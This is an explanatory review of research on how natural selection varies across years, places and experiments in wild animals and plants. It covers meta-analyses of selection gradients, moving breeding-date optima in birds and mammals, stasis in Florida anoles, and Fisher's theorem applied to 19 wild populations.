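Two later analyses looked for a lasting trend in selection during recent warming. *No evidence that warmer temperatures are associated with selection for smaller body sizes* (Siepielski, Morrissey and colleagues, 2019) combined 39 studies of body size in animals. Selection consistently favored larger individuals, and its strength did not depend on the temperature or the year. At the sites with selection gradients, the climate had warmed by 0.043 °C a year, or about half a degree over the median study length of 12 years. Ordinary differences between warm and cold years gave the analysis a wider range of temperatures than this warming did. Birds supplied 1,333 of the 1,595 gradients, so the result is less certain for other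 animals.

*Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* (2019) likewise reports no significant trend over the years in selection on seasonal timing or morphology. This rules out a steady shift large enough to detect, but selection could still change irregularly from year to year.

### Changing the environment on purpose

Researchers can show more convincingly what causes selection to vary by altering the environment themselves and measuring selection under each condition. In *What Are the Environmental Determinants of Phenotypic Selection*, Caruso, Martin and colleagues (2017) compiled 879 gradients from 51 papers on such experiments. In some experiments, researchers changed the number of predators or competitors, the temperature, or the soil moisture. In others, they transplanted organisms to different sites. About two thirds of the gradients were for plants.

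The team compared the experiments with 953 gradients from the earlier databases of selection across years and places. After correction for sampling error, the variance between treatments was 0.0214, about three times the 0.0069 between years and places. Gradients from two treatments would therefore typically differ by about 0.17, and those from two years or places by about 0.09. The average gradient was also larger in the experiments (0.11 compared with 0.06).

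Caruso and colleagues attribute the difference in variance partly to the smaller standard errors in the experiments. Experimental treatments can also be more extreme than the conditions a population usually experiences, and only 30 percent of the gradients came from natural populations in the field. So the experiments are better evidence that the environment can change selection than of how often it does in nature.

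The variance of 0.0069 corresponds to an SD of about 0.083, which expresses the real variation on the same scale as the gradients. If changes between years are about that large and follow a bell curve, selection would reverse in almost a quarter of years for a trait with an average gradient of 0.06, in 11 percent for a gradient of 0.10, and in less than 1 percent for a gradient of 0.20. Selection may therefore reverse quite often when it is weak, but mostly change in strength when it is strong.

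Caruso and colleagues also tested whether other organisms cause more variation in selection than the physical environment does, an idea that goes back to Darwin's emphasis on competitors and predators. Experiments that manipulated competitors, predators or mutualists changed selection about as much as those that manipulated physical conditions. These causes are hard to separate outside an experiment. In the finch drought, a physical change, the lack of rain, affected the birds by making them compete for the remaining seeds.

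Selection was stronger in treatments where average fitness was low, as theory predicts. The variance in relative fitness, which biologists call the opportunity for selection, equals

I = variance of absolute fitness ÷ (average fitness)².

The SD of relative fitness is the upper limit for the gradient of a single trait in SD units. This limit is 1 if half the animals survive, and it was 2.4 in the finch drought. Heavy mortality doesn't guarantee strong selection, but gradients tended to be larger under poor conditions across these experiments. A population may therefore tolerate much more variation in good years than in bad ones.

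### Short-lived animals and plants

Most of the long records come from birds and mammals, which can often survive a bad season and breed later. An insect that lives for one year can't put off breeding until the next, so selection on insects might fluctuate more. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that only four of the invertebrate studies in two of the main surveys covered more than two generations.

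The team studied field crickets in a meadow in northern Spain, where each generation lives for a year. They tagged the adults, filmed them with up to 133 cameras, and used DNA to work out how many of each cricket's offspring reached adulthood. They analyzed eight traits over eight generations between 2006 and 2014. The traits included body size, lifespan, mating behavior and the date a cricket became an adult.

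Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that selection gradients differed substantially between years for several traits, but they found evidence that selection changed from positive to negative only for the date of adulthood. This is some of the best evidence for short-lived animals, because they measured success over the whole adult life and in many generations. However, it comes from one meadow, and some generations were small. With 51 adults, the fewest recorded in a year, the standard error of a gradient would be about 0.14 if relative fitness had an SD of 1. The researchers see no clear consensus on how much selection fluctuates in natural populations.

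Averaging over years can also reveal selection that is hard to see in any one of them. *Integrating viability and fecundity selection to illuminate the adaptive nature of genetic clines*, a three-year field study of plants, found selection that looked weak and variable year by year but added up to strong stabilizing selection on both juvenile and adult traits. Alternating selection can have this effect because fitness multiplies across generations. If a lineage at either extreme of a trait has a relative fitness of 0.84 in one generation and 1.16 in the next, it ends up with 0.84 × 1.16 = 0.97 of its original share of the population. An intermediate lineage with average fitness in both generations keeps its share.

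## Breeding dates of birds and mammals: selection toward a moving optimum

A yearly selection gradient shows whether individuals with larger or smaller trait values did better, but not which value would have been best. When the gradient differs between two years, the best value may have changed, or it may have stayed the same while the population's average changed. Published gradients alone can't distinguish these possibilities, so the dispute over year-to-year reversals did not settle which had happened.

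Breeding date is a good trait for answering this question. Animals that breed too early or too late in the season should raise fewer young, so the best date should fall somewhere in between and depend on the weather. De Villemereuil, Charmantier and colleagues (2020), in *Fluctuating optimum and temporally variable selection on breeding date*, assembled records of individual animals from 39 populations of 21 species (13 birds and 8 mammals). The records covered 9 to 63 years, with an average of 33. The team compared when each female began breeding with her success that season, measured in birds as the number of young that left the nest over the whole season and in mammals as the number that survived to weaning or to one year.

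### A fitness curve with a peak

The team assumed that expected success follows a bell-shaped curve:

W(z) = W_max × exp(−(z − θ)² / (2ω²)).

Here z is a female's breeding date, θ (theta) is the optimum, W_max is the expected success at the optimum, and ω (omega) is the width of the peak. A female that breeds one ω away from the optimum has 61 percent of the maximum success, and one that breeds two ω away has 14 percent. The curve has as many parameters as a regression with a squared term, but it never predicts a negative number of offspring.

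If breeding dates also follow a bell curve, the selection gradient is

β = (θ − z̄) / (ω² + σ²),

where z̄ is the population's average date and σ² is the variance of its dates. In SD units, σ² is 1. Suppose that ω² is 20 and the average is 2 SDs from the optimum. The gradient is then 2/21, or only about 0.10. A population half an SD from the optimum of a much narrower peak would have the same gradient.

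| ω² | Distance from average to optimum | Gradient | Success of an individual 3 SDs from the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 SD | 0.10 | 80% of maximum |
| 20 | 0.5 SD | 0.02 | 80% of maximum |
| 4 | 2 SD | 0.40 | 32% of maximum |
| 4 | 0.5 SD | 0.10 | 32% of maximum |

A small gradient can therefore mean that the optimum is nearby or that the peak is broad. Competition allows more variation when the peak is broad, because unusual individuals then do almost as well as the rest, whereas they do badly on a narrow peak.

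Two bird populations show how the width of the fitness peak affects the strength of selection. Great tits at Hoge Veluwe in the Netherlands lay about 5 days later than their estimated optimum, and hihi, a threatened New Zealand species, lay about 27 days later than theirs. Because hihi laying dates vary much more, both distances are about one SD. The selection gradient is about −0.06 for the great tits, but *Can threatened species adapt in a restored habitat?* reports −0.38 for the hihi. The hihi had the narrowest peak in the 2020 collection, with an ω of 1.8 SDs compared with 3.8 for the Dutch great tits. Part of the difference in gradients may arise because the hihi study counted young that joined the breeding population, while the Dutch study counted young that left the nest.

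### How to estimate an optimum for each year

The great tit figures come from Chevin, Visser and Tufto (2015), in *Estimating the variation, autocorrelation, and environmental sensitivity of phenotypic selection*, who developed the method that the 2020 study extended. It relies on the fact that the logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola:

ln W = a + bz − z²/(2ω²), with b = θ/ω².

Each year has its own slope b, but all years share the same curvature. The optimum for a given year is estimated as ω²b. The model fits all years together and treats the yearly slopes as draws from one distribution, which separates each year's sampling error from movement of the optimum.

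Chevin and his colleagues estimated how the optimal laying date changed from year to year, using 3,782 clutches from 1973 to 2013. A model in which success peaked at a particular laying date fitted clearly better than one in which success only rose or fell with date. The optimum came about 5 days earlier for each extra degree of spring temperature. It varied between years around its long-term trend with a standard deviation of 8.6 days, more than the 5.35 days by which females typically differed within a year. Temperature explained 38 percent of the variation in the optimum between years.

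The optimal laying date was about 33 days before the peak in caterpillars, the chicks' main food. Laying takes about 9 days and incubation 12, and chicks need the most food in the two weeks or so after hatching, so a brood started at the optimum would need the most food around the caterpillar peak. This match is good evidence that the optimum is real, because the model could estimate it from laying dates and fledgling numbers without any data on caterpillars.

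### What the 39 populations showed

For each population, de Villemereuil and colleagues compared models in which the fitness curve was flat, sloped in one direction or had a peak. The models also differed in whether the curve stayed constant or changed between years. Models with a changing curve received 78 percent of the statistical support in birds and 66 percent in mammals. The evidence for a peak was weaker. Models with a peak received 52 percent of the support in birds and 62 percent in mammals, compared with 45 and 30 percent for models with a slope. A peak had the better support in 20 populations. Two others showed no good evidence of selection, and the team left them out of the later estimates.

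The table gives the averages in SD units, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. The first three rows cover only the 20 populations whose data supported a peak. Negative values mean the optimum was earlier than the average date, or that selection favored earlier breeding.

| | Birds | Mammals |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the peak (ω) | 6.2 (3.2 to 9.4) | 4.9 (1.2 to 9.2) |
| Optimum relative to the average date | −3.7 (−7.5 to −0.7) | −1.75 (−6.4 to 3.0) |
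| Movement of the optimum (SD between years) | 1.89 (0.33 to 4.1) | 3.14 (0.34 to 6.7) |
| Average gradient | −0.17 (−0.26 to −0.08) | −0.09 (−0.22 to 0.03) |
| SD of the gradient between years | 0.05 (0.02 to 0.11) | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.36) |

The optimum moved a lot, but the gradients in birds changed little because their fitness peaks were broad. Dividing 1.89 by ω² + 1 gives an SD of about 0.05 for the gradient, as in the table.

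The researchers concluded that selection varied in magnitude but not in direction. In about half of the populations, they found strong evidence that selection never reversed. Reversals were common only where the average gradient was close to zero. This conclusion is better supported for birds than for mammals. Given the average values in the table, selection would almost never reverse in a bird population but would reverse in more than a quarter of years in a mammal population. The mammal averages come from only seven populations and have wide intervals, so it is still uncertain how often selection reverses in mammals.

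The position of the optimum is also less certain than the gradients. If the optimum is 3.7 SDs earlier than the average date, only about one bird in 10,000 breeds that early. The model must then extrapolate from birds that breed later, and its estimate depends on the assumption that success follows a bell curve. The researchers also assumed in advance that ω probably lay between 1 and 10 SDs, which influences the estimate where the data are sparse. The gradients depend much less on these assumptions, and were similar in models with and without a peak.

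### Animals that adjust their own breeding date

A moving optimum changes the gradient only if the population's average fails to move with it. In SD units, the variance of the gradient between years is

var(β) = [var(θ) + var(z̄) − 2cov(θ, z̄)] / (ω² + 1)².

Suppose ω² is 20, the optimum has an SD of 2 between years, and the average breeding date has an SD of 1. If the two move independently, the selection gradient has an SD of 0.11. If they have a correlation of 0.8, its SD is only 0.06. In the correlated case, a biologist who looked only at the gradients would underestimate how much the optimum moved.

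Individuals can produce this correlation by breeding earlier in some years than in others. To separate this flexibility from evolution, de Villemereuil and his colleagues studied females that bred in two consecutive years. A female's genes stay the same, so a change in these females' average breeding date reflects their own adjustment, provided that aging and moves to other habitats have little effect. The researchers compared this change with the movement of the optimum in the 15 populations with enough data.

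The correlation was clearly positive in four of the 15 populations, where it ranged from 0.36 to 0.78. The researchers could distinguish the average for the 11 bird populations (0.25) from zero, but not the average for the four mammal populations (0.13). Birds therefore track the optimum, but far from perfectly. Errors in the estimated optima probably make the tracking look weaker than it is.

Individual flexibility can also account for long-term change. *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* cites a 60-year study in which great tits' laying dates advanced by about 0.02 SD a year, or more than one SD in total. The field researchers think flexibility can explain the advance so far. Flexibility has not been enough at Hoge Veluwe, where, according to *Phenological mismatch drives selection on elevation, but not on slope*, climate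 change has put the birds out of step with the peak in caterpillar numbers and selection for earlier laying has increased.

Flexible animals can have a large advantage even when gradients are weak. In the example with an ω² of 20 and an optimum that varies by 2 SDs, a lineage that always bred on the long-term best date would lose about 10 percent of its success per generation, on average, compared with one that matched the optimum every year. If nearly every animal adjusts its date, few are inflexible enough to show this loss. Competition could therefore allow a wide range of breeding dates in any one year and still penalize a lineage that never changed its date.

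### Why correlation between successive years matters

Suppose the optimum is 2 SDs later than usual this year and the population evolves slightly toward it. If successive years are independent, next year's expected optimum is the usual one, so a population that started at the usual optimum will, on average, be worse adapted after evolving. If the correlation between successive years is 0.8, next year's expected optimum is still 1.6 SDs later than usual, so the genetic change helps.

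This correlation is called autocorrelation. It can't be estimated from a single year's gradient, but Chevin and colleagues cite theoretical work in which it affects long-term evolution and population size at least as much as the variance of selection does. One reason is that deviations in the same direction accumulate, so two populations with equally variable optima can experience very different amounts of cumulative selection. Over many years, an autocorrelation of α multiplies the SD of the summed deviations by about √((1 + α)/(1 − α)), which is 1.7 when α is 0.5 and 3 when α is 0.8.

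Autocorrelation is hard to measure. Chevin and his colleagues simulated 40 years of data with about 50 animals a year, and their method detected autocorrelation in at most a fifth of the simulations when its true value was below 0.4. For the Dutch great tits, they estimated 0.30, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.71. Measuring more animals each year helps only up to a point, because even a biologist who knew every year's optimum exactly would need about 200 independent years to estimate the optimum's variance with a typical error of 10 percent.

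In the 2020 study, only six populations had a clear autocorrelation. It was positive in five populations of blue tits and great tits, and a steady trend over the years could explain this. It was negative in the sixth population, the hihi.

### Why birds keep breeding later than the optimum

If earlier birds consistently raise more young, it is puzzling that the average breeding date stays late. Birds may be competing for territories, with those that breed before their neighbors getting the best ones whatever the calendar date. Under such soft selection, the earliest birds would keep their advantage even if the whole population bred a week earlier.

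Another explanation is nutrition, which could also link antler size to success in red deer. Well-fed birds may lay early and raise more chicks, even if laying early doesn't help them. The fitted curve would then place the optimum too early. *Directional selection and the evolution of breeding date in birds, revisited* (Hadfield and Reed, 2022) examined a classic model of this idea by Trevor Price and colleagues. In the model, well-fed birds lay earlier than is best for them, and selection favors genes that delay laying. Because these birds leave the most young, their genes have the greatest influence on the next generation, and the population as a whole ends up laying late.

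Hadfield and Reed object that if the best date is the same for all birds, evolution should remove the tendency of well-fed birds to lay early. The tendency could persist if well-fed birds benefit more from laying early. But if adjusting to nutrition itself also reduces fitness, their model predicts that the average bird will breed before the true optimum. Nutrition can therefore explain why selection for early laying appears stronger than it is, but it doesn't easily explain why birds would actually breed too late.

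Data on relatives and repeated breeding attempts support the idea that much of the apparent selection is not genetic. Biquet (2022), in *Phenotypic plasticity drives phenological changes*, found no genetic correlation between laying date and success in a bird population where laying date was heritable and early birds did better. The breeder's equation predicted evolution toward earlier laying, while the covariance between genes and fitness correctly predicted none. *Why don't all birds lay early?* reports that in a long-lived migratory seabird, individuals that usually laid early had more success, but a bird's own shifts from year to year had no consistent effect on its success. Early layers may be better parents or have better mates.

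### Counting second broods

The estimate of selection also depends on which young the researchers count. Great tits sometimes raise a second brood, and a female that starts early has more time for one. Defrance, Lambrechts and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond first clutches*, studied great tits in the city of Montpellier and a nearby oak forest from 2011 to 2023. They estimated selection on the date a female laid her first egg, once using only the fledglings from her first brood and once using all her fledglings that season. The table gives the results per SD of laying date, with standard errors in brackets.

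| Measure of selection | Forest | City |
|---|---|---|
| Differential, first broods only | −0.066 (0.039) | −0.011 (0.026) |
| Differential, first and second broods | −0.120 (0.041) | −0.069 (0.026) |
| Gradient for both broods, with the number of eggs held constant | −0.048 (0.034) | −0.007 (0.024) |

When only first broods were counted, selection seemed absent in the city and uncertain in the forest. Including second broods nearly doubled the estimate of selection in the forest and revealed selection for earlier laying in the city. City females that laid earliest had about a 66 percent chance of starting a second clutch, while those that laid latest had almost none. In the forest, the chance fell from 39 percent for the earliest females to 5 percent for the latest.

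Early laying could still help a female even though the gradients in the last row are near zero. Those gradients hold the number of eggs constant, which excludes the main way an early start could help her, by letting her lay more eggs over the season. Defrance and colleagues estimated that such indirect effects made up 63 percent of the total effect of laying date in the forest and 94 percent in the city. These percentages assume that an early start causes the extra brood. If better-fed females both start earlier and have the energy for a second brood, some of the effect is due to their condition.

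Incomplete records add uncertainty. The team usually caught parents when their chicks were at least 10 days old, so it often couldn't identify females whose broods had failed before then. It excluded 468 late clutches, mostly because it didn't know the mother, and kept only 176 later attempts by known females. The excluded clutches may have included both second attempts by early layers and clutches from females that started late.

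For birds, the 2020 study counted fledglings over the whole season, so the omission of second broods can't explain its results. But a seasonal total is only one component of fitness. If raising two broods reduces a female's chance of surviving to the next spring, that total will overstate the advantage of laying early.

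## Lizards in Florida: how traits stay the same when selection fluctuates

Many species in the fossil record look much the same after a million years or more. Biologists call this stasis, which means little or no net change in a trait over many generations. Estes and Arnold (2007), in *Resolving the Paradox of Stasis*, note that Darwin considered it a problem for his theory of gradual change. It has become more puzzling since then, because biologists have found that most traits are heritable and that populations such as the finches on Daphne evolve measurably within a few years. The usual explanation is stabilizing selection, in which individuals at both extremes of a trait leave fewer offspring, so a population that moves away from the best value tends to return to it.

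Field studies seldom detect stabilizing selection. In the 2001 survey by Kingsolver, Hoekstra and colleagues, the quadratic gradients had a median absolute value of 0.10, and 84 percent did not differ significantly from zero. Positive values were about as common as negative ones. Taken at face value, this means that disruptive selection, which favors both extremes over the middle, was about as common as stabilizing selection. Even in the long records of breeding dates in birds and mammals, a fitness curve with a peak was better supported in only about half of the populations.

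### Three generations of anoles

A 2023 study of lizards in Florida suggests how traits could stay the same without steady stabilizing selection. James Stroud and his colleagues followed a community of four species of anole, a group of mostly small lizards. Over three generations, they caught hundreds of lizards, measured their bodies, released them and tried to catch them again. They then tested which body traits predicted survival in each period.

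The lizards' traits stayed about the same over the whole study, as they would under stabilizing selection, yet stabilizing selection was extremely rare in any single period. Stroud told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the results confused him at first: "I thought I was doing something wrong." In some periods selection favored one extreme of a trait, and in others it favored no particular value. According to Stroud's account for Georgia Tech, selection often reversed completely from one year to the next. When the team combined the periods, however, each species had a fitness peak close to its own average.

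Survival multiplies across periods, so reversals can add up to a peak, just as selection that alternates between generations can. Suppose relative survival is 1 + bz in one period and 1 − bz in the next, where z is a lizard's distance from the average in standard deviations. Survival through both periods is then proportional to

(1 + bz)(1 − bz) = 1 − b²z².

If the slopes in two periods are opposite and both of size b, they cancel and leave a curve that peaks at the average trait value, with a quadratic gradient of about −2b². Two opposite gradients of 0.22 therefore produce a quadratic gradient of about −0.10, as large as the survey's median, although neither period had any curvature.

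Small samples could produce some of the same pattern. Dividing a study into five equal periods makes the standard error for each period more than twice that for the whole study. If selection is stabilizing throughout and the curvature in the combined data is three standard errors from zero, each period has only about a 27 percent chance of showing significant curvature. Most periods would then appear to lack stabilizing selection even though it never stopped. Sampling error also creates false reversals, as it did in the databases of repeated studies. Reversals in which both opposing gradients are significant would be good evidence against this explanation.

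Research on Darwin's finches gives Stroud's interpretation some support. Langerhans, one of his co-authors, told NC State that a separate study of several finch species had reached a very similar conclusion at about the same time. Selection on the finches also varied over time but added up to a stabilizing pattern within each species. Langerhans also thinks selection can change substantially over short periods without any obvious environmental cause, which would make reversals hard to predict from records of weather or food.

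The lizard study measured selection through survival, which is only one component of fitness, and three generations are too few to test stasis. Caruso and colleagues estimated that the real variation in selection gradients between years and places has an SD of 0.083. If a trait's gradient varied at random around zero by that much, and its heritability were 0.4, three generations of selection would typically shift its average by only about 0.06 SD, so almost any trait would seem to stay the same.

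### Why a fitness peak is hard to detect

Detecting a curve (a quadratic gradient) takes about twice as many individuals as detecting a slope (a directional gradient) of the same size, because its standard error is about 1.4 times as large in the same sample. If relative fitness has an SD of 1, a biologist needs about 785 individuals for an 80 percent chance of detecting a directional gradient of 0.10, and about 1,570 for the same chance of detecting a quadratic gradient of −0.10. With the survey's median sample of 134, the chance of detecting that quadratic gradient is only 13 percent.

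Chance could also have produced much of the survey's median. With 134 individuals, the standard error of a quadratic gradient is about 0.12, so estimates for a trait with no curvature would have a median absolute value of about 0.08. Low power is therefore a good explanation for the many nonsignificant results, but it does not explain why positive and negative estimates were equally common. If every population had a true quadratic gradient of −0.10, nearly 80 percent of the estimates would be negative, even with such small samples.

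Researchers' widespread failure to double the quadratic coefficient from their software doesn't explain the symmetry any better. In *Estimating Nonlinear Selection Gradients Using Quadratic Regression Coefficients*, Stinchcombe, Agrawal and colleagues (2008) looked at 33 papers published in the journal *Evolution* from 2002 to 2007 and asked the authors what they had done. Of the 32 papers whose method they could confirm, 25 (78 percent) had not doubled the coefficient. Across all the papers, the mistake made quadratic selection look 25 to 40 percent weaker than it was.

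Doubling a coefficient also doubles its standard error, so the correction changes neither the sign nor the statistical significance. Of the 673 estimates in those papers, 51.6 percent were negative both before and after the correction. The corrected median was −0.005, which is almost no curvature.

The mistake can hide a peak when selection acts on combinations of traits. Stinchcombe and colleagues give an example in which the software returns −0.10 for each of two squared traits and −0.15 for their product. Someone who reads these numbers as gradients will infer a saddle, on which individuals with one large trait and one small trait do better than average. The correct values for the squared terms are −0.20, which make the surface a peak, so every departure from the average lowers fitness.

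Another possibility is that most populations have already reached their peak, which leaves little selection to detect. Haller and Hendry (2013), in *Solving the Paradox of Stasis*, tested this by simulating populations for 50,000 generations, with a fitness function that was stabilizing in every generation. They sampled the populations as a field biologist would and ran more than 2.7 billion regressions on the data, but they detected quadratic selection fairly infrequently.

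One reason is that a well-adapted population contains few extreme individuals, so few die because of the trait. If a population is centered on the kind of bell-shaped fitness curve that researchers used for breeding dates, with a squared width (ω²) of 20, imperfect trait values keep its average success only 2.4 percent below the maximum. Bad luck and selection on other traits can easily hide a difference that small. The simulated populations also wandered around the peak. When the average was slightly too high, selection favored lower values, and a survey at that moment could detect directional selection and miss the peak.

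These reasons explain why stabilizing selection is hard to find, but not why biologists so often report its opposite, disruptive selection. In the 2001 survey, 16 percent of estimates were significant, divided fairly evenly between positive and negative, so roughly 8 percent were significantly positive, indicating disruptive selection. Chance should produce only about 2.5 percent. Publication bias may account for part of the excess.

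Haller and Hendry suggest that competition accounts for another part. Birds with medium beaks may be the best at eating medium seeds, but if most birds have medium beaks, they all compete for those seeds. Suppose a bird with an unusual beak would gather 10 percent less food than the others if competition were equal, but has 15 percent more food available because few birds eat the same seeds. It gets 0.90 × 1.15 = 1.035 times as much food as the average bird, or 3.5 percent more. This advantage disappears as unusual beaks become common, so the population's typical beak size stays the same.

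Significant quadratic gradients were usually negative in the simulations without competition. Adding competition made them usually positive, even though the same underlying peak still kept the population in place. Haller and Hendry call this combination of peak and competition squashed stabilizing selection, and argue that a mixture of populations with and without it could produce the survey's symmetrical pattern. The simulations show that this explanation is possible, but how often it applies is uncertain because biologists have confirmed selection in favor of rare types in only a few natural populations.

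### Pale lizards on white sand

These calculations all assume that a trait measured once stays the same, which is often untrue. In *Intraindividual, intraspecific, and interspecific variation shapes natural selection and its detection*, Des Roches, Lambert and colleagues (2025) examined how much this matters in two lizard species, the southwestern fence lizard and the lesser earless lizard. They individually marked lizards in New Mexico, where the white gypsum dunes of White Sands meet dark desert soil, and remeasured them at each recapture over several years.

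The team tested whether each of 15 color and anatomical traits predicted survival. They ran every test three times, using each lizard's first measurement, then its median, then its last. Some traits, such as pelvis width in fence lizards, seemed to affect survival with one choice of measurement but not another. The evidence of selection was consistent for three traits in the fence lizard and only one, head width, in the earless lizard.

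Even the consistent results are modest evidence. The team required a model with the trait to score better on a standard measure of fit than one without it. A trait with no effect passes that test about 16 percent of the time, so with 15 traits, about two per species would pass by chance on any one measurement. Requiring all three measurements to agree lowers that number, but less so for traits that hardly change during a lizard's life.

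Temporary variation in a trait makes a peak in survival harder to detect than a slope. If half of the variation in a single measurement is temporary and has no effect on survival, the estimated directional gradient per SD falls by about 30 percent, while the quadratic gradient falls by half, so detecting the peak would take four times as many animals.

The backs of both lizard species became pale on the dunes within the past several thousand years, almost certainly because pale lizards are harder for predators to see against white sand. Yet measured selection on lightness was weak. Paler lizards survived slightly better in both species, but the model that included lightness did not clearly outperform the model without it.

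Des Roches and colleagues suggest that selection on color was stronger in the past, perhaps because predatory birds have declined. They also think the earless lizards are probably close to their best trait values, while the fence lizards, which interbreed more with lizards from both neighboring habitats, are farther away. That would fit the stronger evidence of selection in the fence lizards. They tested whether survival rises or falls with a trait, so stabilizing selection that keeps a population at the best shade could also have produced the weak result for lightness.

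### What happens over a million generations

Random reversals of selection cannot explain stasis over geological time, because the small changes they cause in the average do not fully cancel. With the SD of 0.083 and heritability of 0.4 used above, the average would typically end up about 3 trait SDs from its starting point after 10,000 generations and about 33 after a million. For a trait to stay in place that long, selection must tend to push the average back toward the best value whenever it moves away. The lizards' fitness peaks would have this effect if they stay in roughly the same place for much longer than three generations.

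Long-run records suggest that something does limit how much traits change. Estes and Arnold used 2,639 measurements of evolutionary change that Gingerich had compiled from 44 sources. The measurements covered living and fossil organisms, from plankton to horned dinosaurs, over intervals from one generation to 10 million generations. On average, traits diverged by only 0.84 SD per million generations.

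Estes and Arnold tested six models of evolution against these data, using realistic values for heritability, population size and the strength of selection. The simplest was genetic drift, random change caused by which individuals happen to reproduce. Populations that start out identical diverge by drift with a variance of

h²t / N

in SD units, where t is the number of generations and N is the effective size of the population. (The effective size is usually smaller than the head count, because some individuals leave more young than others.) With a heritability of 0.4 and an N of 1,000, drift typically changes the average by about 0.06 SD in ten generations and 20 SDs in a million. The real changes were often larger than this over short periods and far smaller over long ones, so drift failed at both ends.

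The other models included natural selection. Estes and Arnold rejected those in which the optimum wanders without limit, varies randomly around a fixed point or moves steadily in one direction, and one in which populations occasionally drift from one fitness peak to another. In the model that fitted the data on every time scale, the optimum shifts by a limited distance, and the population evolves toward the new optimum and stays there. The shift had to be between about 0.3 and 6 standard deviations. They concluded that traits track an optimum that moves within stable boundaries.

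The data support the claim that the optimum moves only within limits more strongly than they support any detailed account of how it moves. The test was only whether a model's predictions fell within a region that covered most of the data, and the successful model usually explained only a modest part of the variation in how much traits diverged. The boundaries are inferred from the range of shifts that fitted. The record may also overrepresent lineages whose optimum moved only a little, because a population is likely to die out if its optimum moves much farther than the width of the fitness peak.

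De Lisle and colleagues describe analyses, including one by Uyeda and colleagues in 2011, in which traits can change rapidly for a handful of generations and then evolve slowly for more than a million years. In these analyses, large bursts of divergence appear only over longer periods. Stabilizing selection could therefore hold a trait near the same value for a very long time, though not permanently.

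A lack of suitable genetic variation is the main alternative explanation for stasis. Estes and Arnold consider it unlikely as a general rule, because most traits are heritable, many living populations evolve quickly when conditions change, and genetic constraints can themselves evolve. Very low heritability alone would not keep a trait's average stable, because even at 0.01, drift in a population with an effective size of 1,000 would typically change the average by about 3 SDs in a million generations. But heritability measured for one trait at a time can overstate how freely the trait can evolve, since genes that improve it may harm another trait. Biologists have not agreed on how much each explanation contributes.

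### A weak gradient and a tight constraint

Very weak stabilizing selection is enough to keep a trait in place. If a population's average moves away from a stationary optimum, its expected distance from the optimum is multiplied by about exp(−h²/(ω² + 1)) each generation. When selection and drift balance, the average typically lies √((ω² + 1)/(2N)) SDs from the optimum. The table applies these formulas from Estes and Arnold's paper to three widths of the fitness peak, again with a heritability of 0.4 and an effective population size of 1,000. It also shows how many individuals are needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting the curvature when relative fitness has an SD of 1.

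| Squared width of the peak (ω²) | Quadratic gradient at the peak | Individuals needed to detect it | Generations to halve a displacement | Typical distance from the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.20 | about 390 | 9 | 0.05 SD |
| 20 | −0.05 | about 6,900 | 36 | 0.10 SD |
| 99 | −0.01 | about 157,000 | 173 | 0.22 SD |

Estes and Arnold describe the selection in the last row as very weak stabilizing selection, and practically no field study could detect it. Yet it halves the average's distance from the optimum in 173 generations, which is almost no time in the fossil record, and keeps the average within about a quarter of an SD of the optimum. An individual 3 SDs from the optimum has about 96 percent of the maximum success, so competition hardly affects it within one generation. But if its descendants all kept the same trait value, after 100 generations the lineage would have less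 than 2 percent of its original share of the population.

The directional gradient is an even poorer guide to how strongly selection keeps a trait near its optimum. It is zero at the peak, however narrow the peak is, and about 0.01 or less at the typical distances in every row of the table. Real gradients are often larger, probably because optima move and populations lag behind them. As with breeding dates, a weak gradient can mean that the trait hardly affects fitness, or that it affects fitness strongly and nearly every individual already has a good value.

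Biologists can tell the two cases apart more easily by studying individuals far from the usual value, and Des Roches and colleagues recommend looking for populations that are probably some distance from their optimum. In a population 2 SDs from an optimum with an ω² of 20, the directional gradient is about 0.10, and biologists would need roughly 870 individuals for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. They would need about eight times as many individuals to detect the curvature of the same peak in a population centered on it.

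## Selection on all traits together in 19 bird and mammal populations

Studies like the one on Florida's anoles measure a handful of body traits, but selection also acts on immunity, digestion, behavior and many other unrecorded traits. Adding up the published gradients doesn't give total selection either, because traits overlap and good food or a good territory can inflate the gradients. The 2004 survey showed that the sum over even 50 traits can look impossibly large. The alternative is to estimate how much of the variation in fitness itself is heritable.

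### Fisher's theorem

The British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher supplied the theory in 1930 and named it the fundamental theorem of natural selection. According to the theorem, as stated in *Genetic variance in fitness indicates rapid contemporary adaptive evolution in wild animals* (Bonnet, Morrissey and colleagues, 2022), the proportional change in average fitness that selection causes in one generation equals the additive genetic variance in relative fitness, V_A(w). This variance is the heritable part of the differences in fitness.

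The theorem follows from the Robertson–Price identity, R = cov(w, a), if the trait is fitness itself. The breeding value a is then the additive genetic part of relative fitness, and the rest of an individual's fitness is unrelated to it, so

R = cov(w, a) = var(a) = V_A(w).

Suppose half the individuals in a population have genes that give them an expected relative fitness of 1.3, and the other half have genes that give them 0.7. The variance in these values is 0.3², or 0.09. If offspring inherit them intact, the first group will make up 65 percent of the next generation. Average fitness relative to the original average will be 0.65 × 1.3 + 0.35 × 0.7 = 1.09, a gain of 9 percent.

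The theorem covers only the change in average fitness that selection causes. Mutation, immigration or a bad year can lower it in the same generation by more than selection raises it. A large V_A(w) shows that some traits are evolving, but not which ones.

### A quarter of a million lifetimes

To estimate V_A(w), researchers need to know how many offspring each animal had in its lifetime and how the animals were related. Bonnet and 39 co-authors pooled records from 19 populations of 6 bird and 9 mammal species. The populations included the red deer on Rum, the great tits at Hoge Veluwe, two populations of hihi, and spotted hyenas in Tanzania's Ngorongoro Crater. The studies had run for 11 to 63 years and together covered 249,430 individuals of both sexes. The team measured fitness as lifetime breeding success, the number of offspring an animal produced, whether or not those offspring survived.

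The count included animals that died young. Most individuals in a wild population leave no offspring and a few leave many, so a bell curve fits the data badly. Bonnet and his colleagues used a model that allows for an excess of zeros and wide variation in the number of offspring. The model uses the pedigree to estimate how closely relatives resemble each other in breeding success, after accounting for causes other than shared genes, such as having the same mother or birth year.

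The average V_A(w) across populations was 0.185, with a 95 percent interval of 0.088 to 0.303, and the median was 0.100. The best estimates for single populations ranged from 0.003 to 0.497, with the hyenas highest. The researchers checked whether each population's interval excluded values below 0.001, since a variance can't be negative and they therefore couldn't test whether the interval included negative values. The interval excluded values below 0.001 in 10 of the 19 populations. In the other nine, selection may still have been causing adaptation, but the data didn't establish it.

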